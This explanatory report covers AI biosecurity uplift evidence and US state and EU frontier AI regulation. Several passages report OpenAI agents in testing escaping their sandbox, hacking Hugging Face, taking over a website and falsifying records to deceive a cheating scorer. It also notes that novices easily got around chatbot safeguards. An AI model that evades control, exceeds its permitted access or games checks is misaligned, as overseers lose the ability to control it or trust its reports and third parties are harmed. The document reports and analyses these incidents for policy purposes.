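Chatbots help novices much more when all the work happens on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

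Even after a fourfold gain in accuracy, novices using chatbots were still wrong most of the time. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique published on Substack, puts their accuracy at about 5% without chatbots and 17% with them. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know what to ask or when to trust the answer.

Tests of models against experts have the same limitation. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model outperformed 94% of the experts. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can give the kind of advice an experienced colleague would. But the questions came from experts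 who already knew how to describe the problem, which a novice may not be able to do.

In a third type of study, people plan an attack on paper and experts grade the plan. Early trials by OpenAI and RAND, with 2023 models, found no significant benefit from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much larger trial by Amazon, which recruited 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the biological part, 139 people with a little relevant education worked with or without an unreleased model, and the graders did not know which plans had AI help. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan.

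Amazon's trial found no material uplift in the biological plans. It did find material uplift in the radiological plans, which makes the biological result more convincing because it shows that the method can detect an effect. Graders rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the assisted biological cases, but their lowest average estimate of the chance that such a plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. These are all judgements about plans that nobody carried out, and Amazon ran the trial to inform its own release decisions.

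A newer trial adds little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small, paper-only comparison of the company's Beam model with Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but says that the result is not statistically significant and that one participant's score was a significant outlier. A trial like this cannot rule out uplift. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, and these should be more informative.

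### Why developers switched on stronger safeguards

Developers have tightened safeguards without waiting for statistically significant evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had to any earlier model, partly because of a small trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with basic internet resources and others with an unsafeguarded Claude as well. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as "notable", but it is very uncertain with groups that small, so Anthropic's decision is better evidence of caution than of a measured danger. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found no trial like Anthropic's at the six other developers it reviewed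 that July.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, the company judges, "with some uncertainty", that they pass the lower threshold but not the higher. In June, Anthropic had called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

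Anthropic has responded by selling one model in two forms. The public version, Fable, has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The safeguards also block legitimate scientists. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred virology work with possible military uses, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By the end of that month, the company had also changed its definition of the higher threshold (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026).

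These may all be sensible decisions, but the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. In November, Anthropic reported on an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, but gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the results, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have been high enough.

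Anthropic has also published evidence from real use, describing on September 10 five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, writes Panjabi (2026) in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. The cases show that trained scientists, whom trials usually leave out, are among those using chatbots for worrying work. They don't establish that anyone was building a weapon, since research on dangerous viruses can serve defence or medicine just as well. In *Anthropic report*, a physician's account of the cases, Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law would have stopped the users if it had not.

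### Sixteen new viruses

The study published in *Science* on August 6, 2026 is a milestone for biological AI models. Scientists at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, used a DNA model called Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. According to The New York Times (2026), they trained Evo further on a well-studied virus and about 15,000 of its closest relatives, and it generated some 700,000 candidates. The team chose 285 of the most promising, made the DNA and put it into bacteria. Sixteen of the genomes, or about 6%, produced working viruses, some of which multiplied faster than the natural virus.

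All 16 viruses infect only *E. coli*, a common bacterium. The scientists had left viruses that infect humans out of Evo's training data, along with similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. The new viruses are also more than 90% similar to known ones, according to Scientific American, and rely on the same underlying biology.

Senator Sanders has correctly said that AI has "been used to create new viruses". Evo generated the genomes, and the viruses do not occur in nature. But he did not mention that they cannot infect people, or that human scientists chose the candidates, made the DNA and tested which ones worked. The example is also weak support for his bill, which is about superintelligence. Evo is a specialised model that needed far less computing power than a frontier chatbot, so a law aimed at the most powerful general-purpose systems would probably not have covered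 it.

The study provides limited evidence about human pathogens. It shows that a model can write a complete working genome for a very small virus when it can learn from thousands of the virus's close relatives. A virus capable of causing a pandemic would also have to infect people, spread between them and make them seriously ill, and the study tested none of these abilities. The Arc team could identify its working viruses by looking for clear dots in a dish of bacteria, but there is no comparably quick and safe way to test whether a virus would spread through a population. Chan and colleagues, writing in September, knew of no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked.

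The precautions are less reassuring than the result because they were voluntary, the model is open source, and Chan and colleagues conclude that leaving dangerous data out of training is not enough by itself. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers do not know how training data translate into ability, or whether full viral design is years or months away. In the same issue of *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised the team's care but argued that the governance needed to steer this technology safely does not exist, as quoted in Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses*.

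### How much does AI lower the barrier?

Sceptics point out that an attacker needs more than information. He must also obtain materials, do delicate work by hand, produce enough of the agent, keep it viable and release it effectively, all without poisoning himself or attracting attention. Panjabi, who advised President Biden on biosecurity, worries about AI but accepts this part of the argument. He writes that an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers".

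The disagreement depends on how much of an attack AI can help with. A modest uplift matters a great deal if it extends to every step, but hardly at all if it stops at planning. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five steps and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each. His overall chance of success is about 3%. If AI raises his chance to 70% at one step, his overall chance rises only to about 4%, but if it does so at all five, his overall chance rises to about 17%. The laboratory trial covered only the middle steps. Its organisers supplied the materials, the tasks were separate from one another, and nobody can ethically test the final steps.

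The most disputed barrier is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, with colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the term lumps together very different skills. Students learn basic techniques every year, in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience, but in the paper's view the simplest routes to misuse don't require that. The trial supports the first point, since more than half of the novices without chatbots learned to grow cells. But that result also weakens the case that AI adds to the danger, because if the internet is enough to teach a basic skill, a chatbot adds little to a risk that already existed.

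AI could make more of a difference by explaining why an experiment has failed, as an experienced colleague would. The virology test suggests that models can do this in writing. People with some training would probably benefit most, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, but no published laboratory trial appears to have studied them. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a large uplift in physical work, but their best evidence comes from novices using models from mid-2025 and is becoming outdated.

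A companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found a worse result, a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. There is reason to be cautious about their judgment, because before seeing the trial's results they had expected 27% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks, about five times the share who did.

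Panjabi proposes that governments decide in advance which findings should trigger action. He names three: someone without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement, an order for a dangerous AI-designed DNA sequence, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience such work requires. A new laboratory trial could produce evidence on the first and third within a year or so. To detect the second, a government would need to see what people are ordering from DNA suppliers.

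## What do California and New York require of AI developers, and can Washington override them?

Nearly all current legal requirements for frontier developers in the United States to disclose information about catastrophic risk come from state law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws require companies to document what they are doing about catastrophic risks and report certain serious incidents to the state. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models or requires state approval before a model's release.

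In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Newsom argued that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and SB 53 requires neither.

### What SB 53 requires

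The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a wealthy parent company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. SB 53 covers a company once it begins training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, and compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

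A large developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Of the law's requirements, this one best fits what happened at OpenAI in July, when the agents were running in internal tests.

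The company chooses what goes into the framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply. It can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company can be fined for breaking its published promises. It can also be fined for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague.

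A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. A developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it keeps internal, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

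The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers both of the dangers that worry lawmakers, expert-level help with a weapon and a model evading control, as well as autonomous cyberattacks and crimes. The incident reporting requirement is much narrower, because none of the listed incidents covers misuse that has not yet caused harm. If a model helped someone design a pathogen and the police caught him before he released it, the developer would not have to report it. The five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September would not have required reports either.

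A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 also protects employees who report danger, but only "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's copy of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.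 If a worker shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments limited the new chapter's protections to covered employees. An engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming log probably has no protection under the chapter. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place. That statute mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous training run may break no law. The new chapter also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

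The highest fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A company with annual revenue just over the $500 million minimum to qualify as large takes in that much in less than 18 hours, and one with $10 billion, which is less than OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025, takes it in within an hour. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a court might multiply the fine, but a fine of this size is unlikely to change a large developer's behavior. Bad publicity and the threat of a wider lawsuit probably matter more.

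SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must report incidents, but the law itself provides no fine if it fails to.

### How New York differs

New York's legislature passed a rather different bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Her amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and cuts the fines, which had been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

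| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Casualty and damage thresholds | More than 50 people or $1 billion | The same |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
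| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but how much stricter it is in practice depends on when the clock starts. Under the governor's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces, the 72 hours start when the company has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone at OpenAI knew, and neither state's deadline would have started running during that time.

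New York may supervise developers better than California, because it is creating an office for the job. Large developers will fund the office through assessments, and the office will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's act, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California assigned supervision to an emergency agency that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not give the agency power to demand documents or inspect laboratories.

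### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The agency later told the news site that the law's purpose is not to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The law's text mostly supports that position, but one part is less clear than Snow's remark suggests.

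The act would apply to OpenAI in the first place. The company is far above the revenue line, and the two models involved very probably exceed 10²⁶ operations, although OpenAI has not published the figures. Whether a report was due then depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody was hurt in July, so this does not apply whatever the agents reached.
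- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they did evade OpenAI's control. But the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury. Again, nobody was hurt.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". No injury is necessary.

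The clause about a catastrophic risk materialising is somewhat ambiguous. The more natural reading is that the harm itself must pass the threshold. One could also argue that the risk of an enormous autonomous cyberattack began to materialise at Hugging Face, and that the harm done there resulted from it. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would make the thresholds almost meaningless for reporting. Under the more natural reading, however, a developer might not have to tell the state if an agent destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone.

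The deception clause is the one OpenAI's lawyers had reason to worry about. Some of the agents had falsified records to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check for cheating. They were trying to subvert the developer's "monitoring" if that word includes such a scorer, but mostly were not if it covers only security systems. It may also matter that the scorer did not actually check for cheating, although the clause refers to the model's deceptive techniques and does not clearly require that they succeed.

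The exception for evaluations in California's law probably would not have excused OpenAI. It appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in stating that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that it had removed safeguards to see the most that the models could do, and that this included evading checks, but that is a strained reading of "designed". Because the exception is limited to the deception clause, it would not help a developer whose agent injured somebody during a test.

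The act gives no baseline for the remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", so it is hard to tell what the risk must have increased from. OpenAI has since written that its models are "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient. That statement would support the argument that the incident revealed a new level of danger. But the falsified records were small and easy to spot, and they were not how the agents got into Hugging Face.

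A report was probably not required, but the deception clause makes that less certain than most accounts suggest. Snow also testified 16 days before the investigators published their findings about falsified records. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's questions, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

In this case, the state would have learned little from a report that it could not read in the news. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced it the next day, before the August 4 deadline that would have applied if the clock had started with that discovery. The gap in the law matters more when a company does not disclose an incident itself. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. OpenAI had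 not disclosed the incident, and SB 53 did not cover it.

The narrow definition was partly a political choice. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. The whistleblower chapter has a slightly different list of critical safety incidents, which includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes property damage. This may be left over from a broader draft. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it called for amendments to strengthen the law and "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

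### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

No company appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 so far. The most serious enforcement has come through older and broader laws. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Neither law requires 50 casualties. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of the community, and the Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices.

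Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safety. He wants civil penalties and a court order that would make the company change its practices, according to Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the state's view, even the largest of these incidents did not have to be reported, though the count alone doesn't show how serious the others were. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

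Bonta can point to OpenAI's own timeline, which shows that staff had warnings in May and June and let testing continue. It is harder to show that OpenAI could have foreseen a break-in at another company. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The suit also shows a weakness in SB 53, which leaves the Office of Emergency Services to rely on what companies send it. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His complaint accuses OpenAI of answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026), but a court can enforce the subpoena. Fifteen states have also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI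 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

News reports of the complaint do not mention a separate claim under SB 53. The act could still apply indirectly, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. A simpler SB 53 case might concern missing disclosures. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If the accusation is right, the state could compare what OpenAI promised with what it published, and would not need to prove injury or deception by a model.

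### Congress declined to block state laws in 2025

State laws could lose much of their force if federal law displaces them, which is called preemption. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that a state rule conflicts with a federal one or intrudes on a field that Congress has taken over. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but there is no comprehensive federal AI statute, so it currently has little to conflict with.

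Supporters of preemption nearly changed that in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and then discussed a five-year version with more exceptions, but the deal fell apart. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders tried that autumn to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed in December.

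The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, since many senators who supported preemption gave up once they saw that they would lose. The proposal also offered nothing in place of the state laws. Senators might vote differently on a bill that replaces state rules with federal ones, and several of the bills now before Congress attempt some version of this.

### The order of December 11, 2025

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws himself, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and made states with such laws ineligible for part of the federal government's $42.5 billion broadband programme.

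The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Of the order's instructions, this one bears most directly on SB 53, which is mainly a reporting and disclosure law. Finally, the order asked two White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI, but the list of exceptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk.

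None of this cancels a state law. A president can direct how federal agencies use their powers, but neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president authority to repeal state statutes. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, and the Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas because neither an act of Congress nor a self-executing treaty authorized it.

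Agencies have the same limitation. The FCC can override state law only where Congress has given it authority, which covers communications but not how companies test AI models. After the FCC gave up its own power to impose net neutrality rules on broadband, it tried to forbid states from making theirs, and a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2019. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general raised their objections a week after Trump's order, in a letter responding to an inquiry that the FCC had opened in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

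The task force can still block state laws if it wins in court. It has two main constitutional arguments, and the first is that a state law unduly burdens commerce between states. SB 53 affects companies and customers everywhere, but the Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the pork came from other states. New York has tried to protect its law by covering only models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

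The other argument is that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. This looks like the greater threat to these laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A company that writes a safety framework must also state its views on a contested subject. But SB 53 lets each developer define its own thresholds and redact trade secrets, and a requirement to report incidents confidentially is much easier to defend than a requirement to publish opinions.

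So far the lawsuits have concerned other laws. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. In April 2026 the Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The task force does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The federal government could also limit SB 53 through its contracts, without a lawsuit. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract forbade a developer to disclose certain information, SB 53 would no longer require the developer to disclose it. This would affect only matters covered by the contract, but most leading developers want to sell to the federal government.

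### One national rule or a federal minimum?

The White House argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, especially small ones, while China catches up. Trump's order also says that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders and that some laws may force models to give false answers. In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress stop states from regulating how companies develop AI.

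There is a serious argument for regulating AI at the federal level. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for people who can't vote there. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence and weapons scientists that a state emergency office does not. Some critics of state regulation are California Democrats. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level".

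The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and both states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue, so those duties affect hardly any start-ups. California's emergency office can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if it is at least equivalent, and New York's new office can do something similar, according to Davis Polk. The patchwork could still get worse if other states add mandatory audits, kill switches or liability rules that clash, which matters to a company planning a model two years ahead.

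State officials and safety advocates mostly want a federal floor, a minimum that every developer would have to meet and that states could exceed. The White House prefers a ceiling, which would bar states from requiring more. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes a related case for letting states go first, arguing that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy.

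Advocates worry that Congress will copy SB 53 and then forbid states from passing anything stronger. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and so depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later, in July, strengthened the group's argument. A federal ceiling with SB 53's definitions would probably have left the attack unreported in every state, and California would have needed an act of Congress to close the gap.

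## What do the European Union and other governments require?

The European Union has gone further than California or New York. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to inspect the most powerful AI models, demand changes to them and order them off the European market. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, and has reportedly begun to use them on OpenAI and Anthropic. But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what a company does while testing a model, and the summer's incidents all happened during tests.

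### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's main duties on catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a broader idea than the American one. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a risk, specific to the most capable models, that can spread widely and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents as examples.

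The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, including fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data (European Commission, *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*), so the notice may be due before training has finished. The developer can then argue that the model is not dangerous despite the computation it used (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

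The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets officials add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. They can do this on their own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. They can also change the threshold and, unlike the official in the FRONTIER Act, could lower it if small models became dangerous. Biological models such as Evo 2 would probably still not be covered, because the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires that the model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

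### The duties, and what the 2026 amendment changed

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must test each model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. They must also protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

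The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death and serious harm to property. A developer might therefore have to notify the EU of an accident that falls far below California's thresholds.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Act's main rules for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 or August 2028. This category is separate from "systemic risk" and mostly concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices. The amendment did not change Article 55 or the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

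### How a developer must judge its own model

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) provides the detail in its chapter on safety and security. The Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting, and companies can choose whether to sign the code.

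A company that signs must first identify the risks its model could pose. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, four are compulsory for every model: loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its criteria for biological weapons are whether the model makes it significantly easier for an attacker to start, which is close to a test of uplift, or significantly increases the damage he could do.

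Next, the developer must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. For biological misuse, it might combine written virology tests with a trial in which novices plan or carry out laboratory work. For loss of control, it might test whether an agent in a simulated company disables a monitor to finish its task. Under the Code, outside evaluators should generally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

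The company must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Companies usually do this by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leaving a safety margin. Anthropic's two biological thresholds are examples of such tiers. Suppose a developer decides not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen unless its safeguards block nearly all such requests. If testing shows that the model can give this guidance and that users can easily get around the safeguards, the risk is unacceptable. The developer must then improve the safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it.

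This method suits biological misuse better than loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A test may show that an agent can break into another company without showing whether it will try. The Code lets developers include such tendencies in their tiers, but the July incidents suggest that they are hard to measure, since few test designers would have foreseen the agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face.

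Signatories must base "go/no-go decisions for model development, release, and use" on whether the risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They send the AI Office a framework describing their general method and a separate report on how they applied it to each model. In California, by contrast, no state official reviews whether a developer's thresholds are sensible.

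The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on July 20. If the Code covers the attack, a first report was due by July 25.

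### Who signed, and what signing changes

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories in the summer of 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

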